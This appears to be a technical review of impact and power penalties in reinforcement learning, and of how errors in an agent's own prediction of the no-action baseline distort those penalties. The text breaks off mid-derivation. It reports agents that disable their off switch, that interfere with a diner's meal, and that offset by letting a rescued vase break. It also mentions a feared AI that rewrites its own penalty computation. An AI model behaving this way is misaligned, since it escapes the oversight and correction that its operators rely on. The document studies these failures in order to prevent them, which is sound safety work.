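# Impact and power penalties whose counterfactual baseline the agent predicts itself

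## Impact penalties and the world without the agent's action

An impact penalty lowers an artificial agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent has changed the world or its own options within it. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Designers usually write rewards that describe the task and omit almost everything else, and the penalty is meant to make up for what they omit. Measuring the agent's changes requires knowing what the world would have been like without them. Nobody ever observes that world, so the penalty has to rely on a prediction of it.

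*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses the standard example of an agent that must get from one point to another as quickly as possible, with a vase in the shortest path. The agent's reward depends on its travel time and not on the vase, so it walks straight through and breaks the vase. The designers could add a penalty for breaking vases, but then they would need others for spilling paint, deleting files, and endless other side effects. Banning all irreversible changes fails too, because an agent asked to make an omelette has to break eggs.

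### The penalised reward

Formal work on the subject treats the world as a Markov decision process. A state is a full description of the world at one moment, an action is what the agent does at that moment, and a policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The transition function gives the actual probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. A world model is the agent's own approximation of the transition function, and it can be wrong. A value function gives the total reward an agent can expect from a state onwards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. The noop is the action of doing nothing, which Krakovna and colleagues define as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

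At time t the agent then receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, sₜ₊₁ is the actual state that follows, and s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state used to judge the agent's effect. The deviation measure d gives the size of the difference between these two states, and β (beta) sets its weight relative to the task reward. Suppose the shortcut that breaks the vase is worth 1 point, the omelette is worth 20, and the penalty for breaking either the vase or the eggs is 5 points after multiplying by β. The agent walks around the vase but still breaks the eggs, because only the omelette is worth more than the penalty.

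In the side-effects literature, the inactive-agent baseline is a reference point for measuring impact, and using it does not imply that the world would be better if the agent did nothing. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes this literature on that ground from work that uses an inactive agent as a standard for judging performance.

### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent was deployed. It requires no prediction, since someone can record the state once. This works well as long as only the agent changes the world. In most environments other things change too, and the agent is also penalized for those changes. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of the turning hands of a clock.

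Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world, a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, to show how an agent responds to such penalties. After each of the agent's actions, the belt moves a dish one square towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent is rewarded for reaching a goal square, and it can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it takes the dish off the belt by stepping into the dish's square. Once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can't restore the starting state, so the penalty rises. The agent can prevent this by taking the dish off the belt, and it did so under both of the more refined deviation measures in the study. An agent with no penalty left the sushi alone most of the time. In this behaviour, called interference, the agent blocks a process that would otherwise have run its course, because the penalty counts the result against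 it.

The inaction baseline removes this incentive. It is the world as it would now be if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent isn't penalized for the meal. But this baseline requires much more prediction. Someone must work out the whole history as it would have gone if the agent had done nothing, including what other people and processes would have done, and this history gets a step longer every time the agent acts. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) write the result as a probability distribution over states, because chance events mean that the agent's inaction could have led to more than one present state. They also note that an earlier proposal, by Armstrong and Levinstein, used the world in which the agent was never deployed as the baseline.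 That world can differ from one with an idle agent, since people may react to the machine's presence.

An inaction baseline can lead an agent to undo its own effects, which is called offsetting. In the second environment of Krakovna and colleagues, a vase on a conveyor belt will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking it off. An episode lasts 20 steps. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so the baseline soon contains a broken vase while the actual world contains a whole one, and the agent is penalized for the difference at every remaining step. Since it keeps the 50 points either way, the agent can minimize the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break, which makes the world match the baseline. The designers wanted the vase saved, so offsetting defeats the purpose of the task.

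Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline to stop this offsetting. The baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done everything the same up to its latest action, and then done nothing instead. Each comparison starts from the previous actual state, so the predictor has to predict only one step without the agent. When the agent lifts the vase off the belt, it is penalized once, for the difference between a vase on the floor and a vase still travelling. At the next step the vase is on the floor whether the agent acts or not, so the rescue adds no further penalty for the agent to offset. Doing nothing is not penalized, since the action and the noop are then the same.

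The fix has a drawback, because offsetting is not always bad. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind may knock over a vase inside. Under a stepwise baseline that takes later consequences into account, the agent is penalized for the future breakage when it opens the door, and the penalty is the same whether or not it then closes the door. The penalty therefore gives it no reason to close the door, whereas the inaction baseline would.

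Both inaction baselines also depend on the noop being a sensible comparison. If the agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent measured against that crash gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. The prediction here is accurate, but the baseline is badly chosen. Mistaken predictions are a separate problem, which can arise even when the designers have chosen the noop well.

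### Delayed effects and inaction rollouts

A single step of inaction is easy to predict, but a penalty that uses it as the baseline misses delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt. Immediately afterwards, the vase is whole in both the actual state and the baseline. Two steps later it breaks. By then it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that last step, so the vase is broken in the baseline too, and the agent is never penalized for it.

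The remedy is to look ahead with inaction rollouts, which are predicted sequences of states in which the agent does nothing from a given state on. The predictor produces one rollout from the actual state and one from the stepwise baseline, and the penalty depends on the difference between them. The vase rides to the end of the belt and breaks in the first rollout but stays on its shelf in the second.

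Krakovna and colleagues compare the two futures at every later step. If V(s) is the value of a state by whatever standard the penalty uses, they replace it with a rollout value:

RV(s) = (1 − γ) · [V(s) + γ·V(s after 1 noop) + γ²·V(s after 2 noops) + …]

Let V be 1 while the agent could still save the vase and 0 once the vase has broken, and let γ = 0.9. Comparing only the present states gives a penalty of 1 − 1 = 0. In the rollout from the baseline, the vase stays whole forever, so the rollout value is 1. In the rollout from the actual state, V is 1 for two steps and 0 from then on, so the rollout value is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19. The difference is 0.81, so setting the vase on the belt immediately incurs most of the penalty for breaking it. Turner and colleagues instead compare the rollouts at one chosen future step, which is simpler to compute but misses whatever happens later.

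With rollouts, the stepwise baseline requires more prediction than it first appears to. The predictor has to simulate one noop from the previous state and then two entire futures of inaction, one of which starts from the agent's actual state, so both sides of the comparison are partly predictions. Lindner and colleagues also object that if the agent jumps, its rollout contains the jump but no plan for landing, because the imagined agent can do nothing further. They suggest that the rollout after the agent's action should follow some other policy, such as the agent's current one.

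### Measuring the deviation

A natural way to measure deviation is to ask how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Define the reachability of a state z from a state s as

R(s; z) = the largest expected value of γᴺ over all policies

where N is the number of steps that the policy takes to get from s to z. With γ set to 1 this is simply the best achievable probability of ever getting there. The simplest penalty is then 1 − R(s; s′), the difficulty of returning from the actual state s to the baseline s′. It has an obvious defect. After any irreversible action it stands at its maximum of 1, so an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred more for free.

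Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed, looks at all states instead of one. It is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline:

d_RR(s; s′) = (1/n) · Σ_z max(R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0)

where n is the number of states and the sum runs over every state z. Take a toy world that contains two vases and nothing else. It has four states, and with both vases whole the agent can reach all of them. Breaking one vase puts two of the four out of reach, so with γ = 1 the measure is 0.5. Breaking both leaves only one state and gives 0.75, whereas the simpler penalty would be 1 in both cases.

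Reaching states is a thin notion of what an agent can do, and Turner and colleagues replaced it with rewards. They give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, extra goals that it does not pursue but whose achievability it tracks. The attainable utility V_r(s) is the most reward, in expectation and after discounting, that the agent could collect from state s if it devoted itself to the auxiliary reward r. The measure is the average change over the m auxiliary rewards:

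d_AU(s; s′) = (1/m) · Σ_r |V_r(s′) − V_r(s)|

In their version, the agent compares the utility attainable after its action with that attainable after a noop, and divides the total difference by a scaling term so that the size of the auxiliary rewards does not matter. The auxiliary rewards need not resemble what the designers care about. Five randomly generated ones were enough in the study's gridworlds. Relative reachability is roughly the special case with one auxiliary reward per state, each equal to 1 in its own state and 0 elsewhere.

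### Losses, changes and gains

The two formulas also differ in a way that matters more for what follows. Relative reachability sets negative terms to zero, so it penalizes only losses, while attainable utility takes absolute values and so penalizes every change, including gains. Either rule can be used with either measure. A losses-only rule lets an agent improve things without penalty. In the vase environment, it also prevents offsetting under the full inaction baseline, provided that reachability is undiscounted. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so no state is lost and the agent has no penalty to avoid by offsetting.

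Turner and colleagues nevertheless chose to penalize all changes, because an agent that evades its off switch gains attainable utility, and a losses-only penalty would not penalize that gain. Their choice also penalizes improvements. Lindner and colleagues remark that an agent that found a costless way of removing carbon dioxide from the air ought to use it, and that a penalty on impact as such would discourage it from doing so. Practice remains divided, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline but penalizes only negative effects.

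A power penalty charges for the gains. Power in this sense is the ability to reach goals of many kinds, and the penalty for an auxiliary reward r is

max(V_r(s) − V_r(s′), 0)

averaged over the auxiliary rewards as before. An agent that acquires money, computers or control over other people can do better at nearly any goal than it could have done by standing still, and it pays for the margin. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), puts attainable utility to this use alongside the older one: it asks whether people can build capable agents that have limited impact and do not seek power on their own, before anyone knows how to align such agents fully with human interests.

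### Who predicts the baseline

All these penalties contain s′, which cannot be measured unless it is the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues computed it from a perfect model of their gridworlds, which no agent outside a simulation will have. More recent designs leave the prediction to the agent. The 2025 self-imagination method estimates the value of acting and of not acting from situations the agent imagines. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, computes attainable utility from the agent's beliefs about a world it sees only in part, and defines the noop as leaving the state unchanged. That definition replaces the prediction with an assumption that nothing changes when the agent does not act, which would be false in the sushi restaurant, where the belt keeps moving.

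In a deployed agent, the baseline would probably come from the agent's own world model, which it also uses to choose its actions. If the model is wrong about what would have happened, the agent may be penalised for changes it did not cause or avoid a penalty for changes it did. Such an error also alters what the agent does next, because it chooses actions by their penalised reward. It remains unclear how large these distortions become, in which direction they run, and whether an agent that gets more reward from a mistaken baseline will tend to keep it.

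## How existing penalties obtain the counterfactual

Designers of impact penalties have obtained the counterfactual, the world without the agent's action, from a simulator, from values the agent has learned, or from the agent's own probability estimates. Experiments with a simulator could not show the effect of wrong predictions, because the simulator made none. In the experiments with learned values, predictions could be wrong, but the studies did not measure the errors, and in most of the tasks nothing happens unless the agent acts.

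### Noop outcomes from a simulator

Krakovna and colleagues trained their agents by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. Each entry estimates the total discounted reward for taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The agent adjusts the entry slightly each time it takes that action in that state and observes the result. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, or complete runs of the task. It began by acting at random, did so less and less over the first 9,000 episodes, and always chose the action with the highest entry in the last 1,000. The published scores are averages over 20 repetitions with different random seeds.

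The perfect model supplied every noop outcome, which kept learning errors out of the baseline. The researchers left computing the baseline without such a model "to future work". The agent still had to learn the deviation measure, the other half of the penalty. For relative reachability, it kept its own record of which states lead to which. This record began empty, and the agent added routes as it found them. In a world of n states, an empty record gives a penalty of 1/n for any deviation, since only the baseline state itself appears to be lost. In a large world the penalty therefore starts near zero, however much damage the agent does, and the agent has to explore before the measure becomes informative.

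The scores run from 0 for the undesired behaviour (interference in the sushi restaurant, offsetting in the vase world) to 1 for the desired one.

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Starting state | 0 with relative reachability and with attainable utility | Good with every measure |
| Inaction | Near 1 with every measure | 0 with discounted relative reachability; good with the undiscounted, losses-only version |
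| Stepwise | Near 1 with every measure | Good with every measure |

Two results in the study don't fit the general pattern. With the simplest measure, the difficulty of returning to the baseline, the agent left the sushi alone even when the baseline was the starting state. The person's meal makes that state unreachable whatever the agent does, so the penalty stays at its maximum and has no influence on behaviour. In the vase world, agents penalised using attainable utility with the inaction baseline, discounting and a losses-only rule only sometimes put the vase back. Krakovna and colleagues think this is probably because the learned values had not settled. If they are right, unsettled values were enough to change the agent's behaviour even though every noop outcome was correct.

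If the study were repeated with a learned baseline, its method for setting β, the weight of the penalty, could also hide prediction errors. For each penalty in each world, the researchers tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that did best on a hidden score of what the designers really wanted. If a mistaken predictor doubled every penalty, the same search could settle on half the weight, so the mistake would not show in the results. Designers could not tune the weight this way outside a test environment, because they would have no hidden score to use.

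Even a perfect model did not cover every case. To compute rollout values, the study used a function I(s) that gives the state following s after a noop. The definition of the rollout value then implies

RV(s) = (1 − γ) · V(s) + γ · RV(I(s))

which works only if a noop has a single possible outcome. That condition failed in a further world with an off switch, so the study has no stepwise results there. In a static world, where nothing changes unless the agent acts, I(s) is simply s and the rollout value equals V(s). The study's box-pushing world is static. If the agent does nothing the box stays where it is, and the inaction baseline is the starting state. A static world can show whether a deviation measure works, but it hardly tests a baseline predictor, because a predictor that always answers "no change" is right every time.

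### Values learned by trial and error

The attainable utility method of Turner and colleagues can do without a simulator, because it never needs to name a baseline state. Before scaling, the penalty is

Σ_r |Q_r(s, a) − Q_r(s, noop)|

where each Q_r is a learned table for one auxiliary reward r. The prediction of the counterfactual is inside the second term, which has the true value

Q_r(s, noop) = r(s, noop) + γ · Σ_z P(z | s, noop) · V_r(z)

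Here P(z | s, noop) is the probability that state z follows state s when the agent does nothing. A learned table combines this probability with the value of z into one number. If the number is wrong, nobody can tell from it whether the agent mispredicted the world or misjudged what it could achieve there, whereas a predicted state could at least be compared with a real one.

The agent updates a table entry only when it takes that action in that state, so Q_r(s, noop) depends on the times it did nothing in s. These were plentiful in this study because the gridworlds had only five actions and a few dozen states, and the agent trained for many episodes. It explored at random for 4,000 episodes, then mostly followed its table for another 2,000.

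Turner and colleagues also prove that the learned penalty converges to the true one, and their proof bounds the error. Each auxiliary reward r adds at most the error in Q_r(s, a) plus the error in Q_r(s, noop). With m auxiliary rewards, the penalty is within ε of its true value if every Q-value is accurate to within ε/(2m). An error in the noop's value can therefore enter the penalty at full size, although it cancels if the agent makes the same error about the action. The convergence guarantee assumes a finite number of states and an agent that keeps trying every action in every state forever, and a deployed agent would satisfy neither condition in practice.

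The experiments covered five small worlds, with a crate that can get stuck in a corner, a pacing human, an off switch, a vase on a belt, and a pallet moving towards a person. Most agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model. One, called model-free, acted only on its learned values. The standard planning version of attainable utility preservation behaved well in all five worlds. The model-free version behaved well in four, but in the other it disabled the off switch.

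The two agents differed in how far they looked ahead, as well as in whether their predictor was perfect or learned. The planner compared auxiliary values at the end of inaction rollouts that reached the ninth step, while the model-free agent compared them after a single step. Turner and colleagues attribute the failure to the single-step comparison, which leaves out most of what disabling the switch will later make possible. Their explanation is convincing because the planner took its auxiliary values from the model-free agent's table and still succeeded five out of five times when it used a model to look ahead.

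The crate world gives better evidence that poor estimates do harm. The model-free agent did best there with a discount factor of about 0.996 and got worse as the factor approached 1, because values that depend on the distant future take more experience to learn. This shows that badly learned values hurt performance, but it doesn't separate errors in the value of doing nothing from errors in the value of acting.

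### Learned values in a larger world

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Wainwright and Eckersley, introduced a much harder set of test environments. They are built on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent moves through the grid, creating and destroying cells to earn reward, and its side effects are the damage it does to patterns of green cells. There are billions of possible states, too many to store in a table. *SafeLife 1.0* concluded that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds.

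Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, got attainable utility preservation to work there without giving the agent a simulator. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps and collected views of the grid. A neural network learned to compress each view into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, a second network learned the action values for this reward. The researchers then froze the second network and trained the agent for 3.9 million steps on the task reward minus the penalty, gradually raising the penalty's weight.

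Because the network was frozen before the agent began its task, nothing the agent did during the task could retrain the baseline estimate of what follows from doing nothing. But the agent could reach situations that were rare or absent in the earlier training, and no new experience would then correct the estimate.

The table compares the penalized agent with one trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on the task reward alone.

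| Task | Does the world change by itself? | Side effects relative to PPO | Reward relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells, easy version | No | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | No | About 75% | About equal |
| Build grey cells, more green cells present | No | 63% | Lower |
| Build grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | Yes | 39% | 11% higher |

Only the last task needs a good baseline, as the results of a cruder penalty in the same study show. That penalty penalized the agent for every cell that differed from the starting state. In the three static tasks it limited side effects well, and in two of them it beat attainable utility preservation, though its agents earned less reward. In the last task, where yellow cells appear by themselves, its agents wandered erratically and usually earned no reward. The agent with learned values did well in that task, which is the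 best evidence in these experiments that a learned estimate of inaction can be good enough to be useful.

It is less clear how well the result carries over to other settings. The researchers tested the agents on the same levels used for training, normally eight at a time, and side effects tended to rise with the number of levels. In a second set of runs on the easy building task, side effects under the default settings were just over half of PPO's, compared with 28% in the first set. Based on the study's data, performance seems to depend on which levels the random generator produces.

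SafeLife's scoring rule would have allowed a direct check of the baseline. The score compares the green cells at the end of an episode with those that would have been there if the level had run undisturbed for the same time. The evaluators could therefore simulate the world without the agent, while the agent had only a learned estimate of that world's value. Turner and colleagues report how the agents behaved but don't check that estimate against the simulation.

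The closest they come to testing whether worse predictions lead to more damage is an experiment on the auxiliary reward. The first network compressed each view into 4, 16 or 64 numbers instead of one, and the auxiliary reward was a random weighted sum of them. These rewards were harder to learn, and in most settings the agents had more side effects, presumably because the action values were poorly learned. This is only some evidence that worse predictions lead to more damage, because the change also altered the reward itself, and a poorly trained network gives inaccurate values for acting as well as for doing nothing. Agents with four or eight auxiliary rewards also did worse than agents with one, although more had helped in the earlier gridworlds, and the researchers could not explain why.

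For future work, Turner and colleagues suggest learning the difference Q(s, a) − Q(s, noop) directly instead of learning both values and subtracting. The agent would then not have to learn what the two values have in common. But the baseline would be harder to inspect, because the agent would no longer have a separate estimate of the value of doing nothing.

### Self-imagination

In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the agent draws several reward functions at random and learns a table of action values for each from its real experience. The penalty is the average amount by which an action's value falls short of the noop's. The agent's prediction of inaction is a learned number, as in attainable utility preservation. Despite its name, the "self-imagination" method does not generate any future states.

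The main novelty for the baseline is the rule for updating the tables:

Q(s, a) ← max[ Q(s, a), r(s, a) + γ · max Q(z, a′) ]

where z is the state that actually followed and the inner maximum runs over the next actions a′. An entry can rise but can never fall. That does no harm if every action always has the same result. In a world with chance events, an entry would record the luckiest outcome the agent had ever met. Suppose that a vase on a shelf survives a storm one time in a hundred when the agent does nothing. After one lucky storm, the noop's value would be that of a world with a whole vase, and the penalty could charge the agent for a loss that inaction would almost never have prevented. A lucky outcome after some other action would lower the penalty for that action instead. Both effects follow from the formula, and the experiments could not have revealed either, because their world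 has no chance events of this kind.

That world comes from a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent has to cross a small grid to a goal, and breaking vats can shorten the route. It earns 1 point for arriving and loses 0.01 per step. In the basic layout, with nobody in the vats, an agent trained without the penalty left 3.8% of the vats intact at the end of training, compared with 99.5% for an agent trained with it. When the vats were arranged in a C shape, the penalty raised the share left intact only from 49.9% to 66.6%.

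The second result is hard to interpret. Tong and colleagues say their full method takes a detour in the C-shaped layout and breaks nothing, yet its average there is also 0.666, so perhaps only some training runs found the detour. Badly learned values could be the reason, but the weight of the penalty also matters, since agents in both layouts smashed vats for a short cut when the researchers set it low.

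In the basic layout, an agent with only the penalty almost never rescued a trapped person, with a rescue rate of 0.003. The full method, which also rewards the agent for improving the trapped person's position, had a rescue rate of 0.998.

These figures provide little evidence of how well an agent can predict the results of inaction. The vats and the trapped people stay as they are until the agent acts, so the noop's value only had to reflect the agent standing still. Nayebi's definition of the noop as leaving the state unchanged would have been correct here.

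### The world with the agent switched off

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, ask for a much larger prediction, since their baseline is a world in which nobody ever turned the AI on. To give that world a definite meaning, they imagine that the start signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let X be the event that the signal gets through and ¬X the event that it doesn't. The AI then maximizes

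u − μ · R

where u is its task, R is the difference between the world given X and the world given ¬X, and μ (mu) does the work of β. In one version, the designers list millions or billions of varied facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is the largest gap between the probability of any combination of these facts given X and its probability given ¬X.

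The AI estimates both probabilities itself, so nobody has to measure all these facts, and its estimate of R is the penalty. If the AI cannot predict some fact, its two probabilities for it will probably be close together, so accidental effects that spread through chaotic processes such as the weather add little to the penalty. The paper treats this as an advantage, but ignorance can hide important effects in the same way. Suppose the AI's activity raises the chance of a market crash from 0.1 to 0.6, but the AI has no idea how its activity affects markets. It might put the chance at 0.3 in both cases, and the crash would then add nothing to the penalty.

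An agent that learns Q(s, noop) can try doing nothing and observe the result, but a running AI can't observe a world in which it stayed off, so it has to predict that world from general knowledge. People in that world would notice that the AI had failed to start. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that the engineers would probably just try again, so the baseline would soon contain the AI it was supposed to leave out. They mention possible ways to make the AI disregard such attempts but don't work them out. They also recommend sealing the AI in a box, so that outsiders can't see whether it is on and its mere existence affects the world as little as possible.

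The paper conditions on ¬X using ordinary conditional probability for simplicity, but concedes that a causal counterfactual might be better. Conditional probability describes what the AI would believe on learning that the signal had been blocked, which could also be evidence about other things. If power cuts also stop the signal, for instance, then power cuts are more likely given ¬X, and the AI would seem to have prevented them. A noisy gas that affects only the wire keeps this problem small.

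In another version of R, the AI estimates what an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power would conclude about whether the AI had been on. Armstrong and Levinstein worry about leaving such calculations to the AI, because an AI that can rewrite itself might change the part that computes the probabilities. Their paper is theoretical and tests none of these constructions.

### Predicting other people

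Other people make any baseline harder to compute, because they respond to what the agent does. Suppose the agent pushes a vase within reach of a person, who then decides to break it. Without the push the vase would be whole, so a plain comparison with inaction would count the person's decision against the agent. One way to divide the responsibility is to simulate, for each step of the plan, a history in which the agent stops at that step and the people around it respond to what they have seen so far. The number of simulations grows only with the number of steps, but each one needs an accurate prediction of how people would behave in a situation that never arose. The scheme assumes an omniscient agent, one that perfectly models other people and the consequences of every action, so the baseline error is zero by definition. An agent with a powerful but imperfect model would need separate treatment.

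Another option is to measure impact against what people expected the agent to do, instead of against inaction. This would suit the car on the winding road, because people expect ordinary driving, which would then count as having almost no impact. But this baseline is also a counterfactual, since it still requires predicting how the world would have gone if the agent had acted as expected. It also requires finding out what people expected, and even one person may not have a single clear expectation. Counterfactuals are hard to predict, but a penalty that has to allow for a changing world may be unable to avoid them.

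### The experiment nobody reports

None of these papers measures how the penalty changes when a learned model replaces a perfect one and everything else stays the same. The sushi and vase worlds would be an easy place to start. At every step, the simulator would give the true noop outcome and a learned model would predict it, and the difference between the two resulting penalties would be the effect of the baseline error. The test would have to keep β fixed, so that tuning couldn't hide a constant bias, and use the same deviation measure and number of rollout steps in both conditions. It should also train the agent on the learned model's penalty, because a policy trained on the correct penalty might never visit the states where the model is wrong.

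## How a wrong baseline distorts a side-effect penalty

Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that an agent needs a default world, a measure of impact and a prediction model to judge its own impact. The calculations below assume that only the prediction model is wrong. The results follow from the published penalty formulas, but were not what the studies behind those formulas set out to test.

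Take a single auxiliary reward. Let V be its attainable utility after the agent's action, and B its attainable utility in the true baseline. The true loss is L = B − V, which is negative if the action improved matters. The agent doesn't know B and uses a prediction, B + b, where b is the baseline error. The two main penalty rules then become

losses-only: max(B + b − V, 0) = max(L + b, 0)

absolute: |B + b − V| = |L + b|

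Both rules treat the error as if it were part of the loss.

### Fixed errors

Suppose first that b has the same value everywhere. Each cell of the table gives the losses-only penalty and then the absolute one.

| True effect of the action | Correct prediction | b = −2 | b = +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| Loss of 2 | 2 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 4 / 4 |
| Loss of 5 | 5 / 5 | 3 / 3 | 7 / 7 |
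| Gain of 2 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 4 | 0 / 0 |

With b = −2, the agent predicts that the world without its action would be 2 points worse than it really would be. The losses-only rule then gives no penalty for losses of up to 2, and its penalty for larger losses is 2 too low. The absolute rule does more harm because it gives the agent a reason to cause damage, rather than only permitting it. Its penalty is lowest when V equals the predicted baseline, B + b, so the agent gets a penalty of 2 for leaving things as they are and none for doing exactly 2 points of damage.

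With b = +2, a harmless action receives a penalty of 2 under either rule. This doesn't make damage more attractive, because a loss of 5 still adds 5 to the penalty. But the agent can avoid the extra penalty by raising V above its true baseline level. Gains aren't supposed to affect the penalty under a losses-only rule, but with a positive error, gains of up to b reduce it.

Designers can't correct a fixed error by changing the weight β, because β multiplies the error along with the loss and leaves the zero point in the wrong place.

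### How interference comes back

The inaction baseline removes the agent's reason to interfere with the diner in the sushi restaurant only if the model correctly predicts the meal. Let V be 1 while the dish is uneaten and 0 afterwards. If the agent does nothing, the diner eats, so the true baseline B is 0. If the model wrongly predicts that the dish would stay uneaten, the predicted baseline b is 1. Under either rule, the agent then receives a penalty of β at every remaining step after the meal. If it takes the dish off the belt instead, V stays at 1 and it receives no penalty, so the wrong baseline gives it a reason to stop the diner from eating.

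If a model always predicts that nothing changes, its inaction baseline is the starting state. Existing experiments with starting-state baselines therefore show how an agent with this extreme prediction error would behave. In the experiments of Krakovna and colleagues, agents with a starting-state baseline took the sushi off the belt. Turner and colleagues got a similar result in their world with a pallet moving towards a person. An agent with the starting-state baseline stopped the pallet, while otherwise identical agents with either inaction baseline let it pass. Neither group presents its result as a test of prediction errors.

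A smaller error in the model can also lead the agent to interfere. Suppose the model gives a probability p that the dish would stay uneaten, when in fact the person always eats it. Under the losses-only rule, letting the person eat incurs an expected penalty of p, while taking the dish incurs none. Taking the dish also requires no extra time in this world, so even p = 0.01 is enough to make the agent take it. Under the absolute rule, taking the dish incurs an expected penalty of 1 − p, the predicted probability that the person would otherwise have eaten it, so interfering has the lower penalty only if p is above one half. The losses-only rule is therefore more sensitive to this kind of mistake.

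The opposite mistake can lead the agent to destroy things. If a vase would be safe but the model predicts that it would break anyway, b is −1. A losses-only agent can then smash the vase without penalty. An agent with the absolute rule is penalized at every step while the vase is whole, and can stop the penalties by breaking it.

The stepwise baseline limits these effects but doesn't remove them. If the agent's model wrongly predicts that the belt stands still both when the agent walks and when it does nothing, the two errors cancel and the agent has no reason to touch the dish. But if the model predicts that the belt moves when the agent walks and stops when it does nothing, then just before the dish reaches the person, walking appears to cause the meal. The agent can avoid the penalty by removing the dish. It can also avoid the penalty by standing still, in which case the person would still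 eat, because the belt is in fact moving.

### Errors that vary

Errors can also vary between states and actions without being biased in either direction. Suppose the error e in the predicted difference between baseline and outcome follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, in the same units as the loss. The average absolute penalty for a harmless action is then the average size of e, √(2/π), or about 0.80. The losses-only rule halves this average because it doesn't penalize negative errors.

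| True loss | Average absolute penalty | Average losses-only penalty |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (a gain) | 1.17 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.17 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The agent's choices depend on the differences between these rows. A correct penalty is 1 higher for a loss of 1 than for no loss. With noisy predictions, that difference shrinks to 0.37 under the absolute rule and 0.68 under the losses-only rule. Under the absolute rule, the penalty for a loss of 3 is still 2.20 higher than for no loss, so noise mainly hides damage of about its own size or smaller. If the loss and the standard deviation both double, the penalties also double.

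The averages also assume that the agent doesn't favour actions whose errors happen to lower the penalty, which is optimistic for an agent that chooses actions by their penalised reward.

Adding more auxiliary rewards does not remove the noise, although one might expect errors to average out. The penalty takes the size of each difference first and averages afterwards:

(1/m) · Σ_r |L_r + e_r|

The formula makes every error positive before averaging, so a positive error for one reward can't cancel a negative error for another. Turner and colleagues used 30 auxiliary rewards by default in their gridworlds. If the 30 errors are independent with standard deviation 1, a harmless action still receives an average penalty of 0.80, the same as with one reward. Using 30 rewards only reduces the penalty's standard deviation, from 0.60 to 0.11.

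Averaging the signed differences before taking the absolute value would reduce noise more. With 30 rewards, it would cut the average penalty for a harmless action to 0.15. But it would also let a real gain for one goal cancel a real loss for another, hiding the changes that having many goals is meant to detect. The errors are unlikely to be independent anyway, because if the model wrongly predicts that a vase would have broken, the mistake affects every auxiliary reward that depends on the vase.

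This algebra predicts that the average penalty from noise stays the same as auxiliary rewards are added, so it doesn't explain why adding more of them led to worse results in the larger SafeLife environments. Something else must have changed, such as how well the agents learned each value.

### Errors that both sides share

So far only the size of the error in the difference has mattered. In most designs, however, the agent estimates both sides of the comparison, and an error that appears on both sides cancels. If the two estimates have errors of standard deviation 1 with correlation ρ (rho), the error in their difference has standard deviation

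√(2 − 2ρ)

If the errors on the two sides are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, their difference has a standard deviation of 1.41, which is worse than having an error on one side only. With a correlation of 0.9, it is 0.45. Under the absolute rule, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.9 lowers the average penalty for a harmless action from 1.13 to 0.36 and raises the extra penalty for a loss of 1 from 0.27 to 0.65.

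Some sharing is probably essential, because the values are usually much larger than the differences between them. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that, for an agent trained on the video game Seaquest, the average value of a state was about 15 and the gap between the best and second-best actions was about 0.04. An error of 1% in the state's value is 0.15, nearly four times that gap. These figures are for the game's own reward, and a noop may differ more from the best action than the second-best action does. Still, a penalty built from differences this small would be mostly noise if the two errors were independent.

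The dueling design makes part of the error common to every action. *An Analysis of Action-Value Temporal-Difference Methods That Learn State Values* (2025) writes it as

Q(s, a) = V(s) + Adv(s, a) − (average of Adv over all actions in s)

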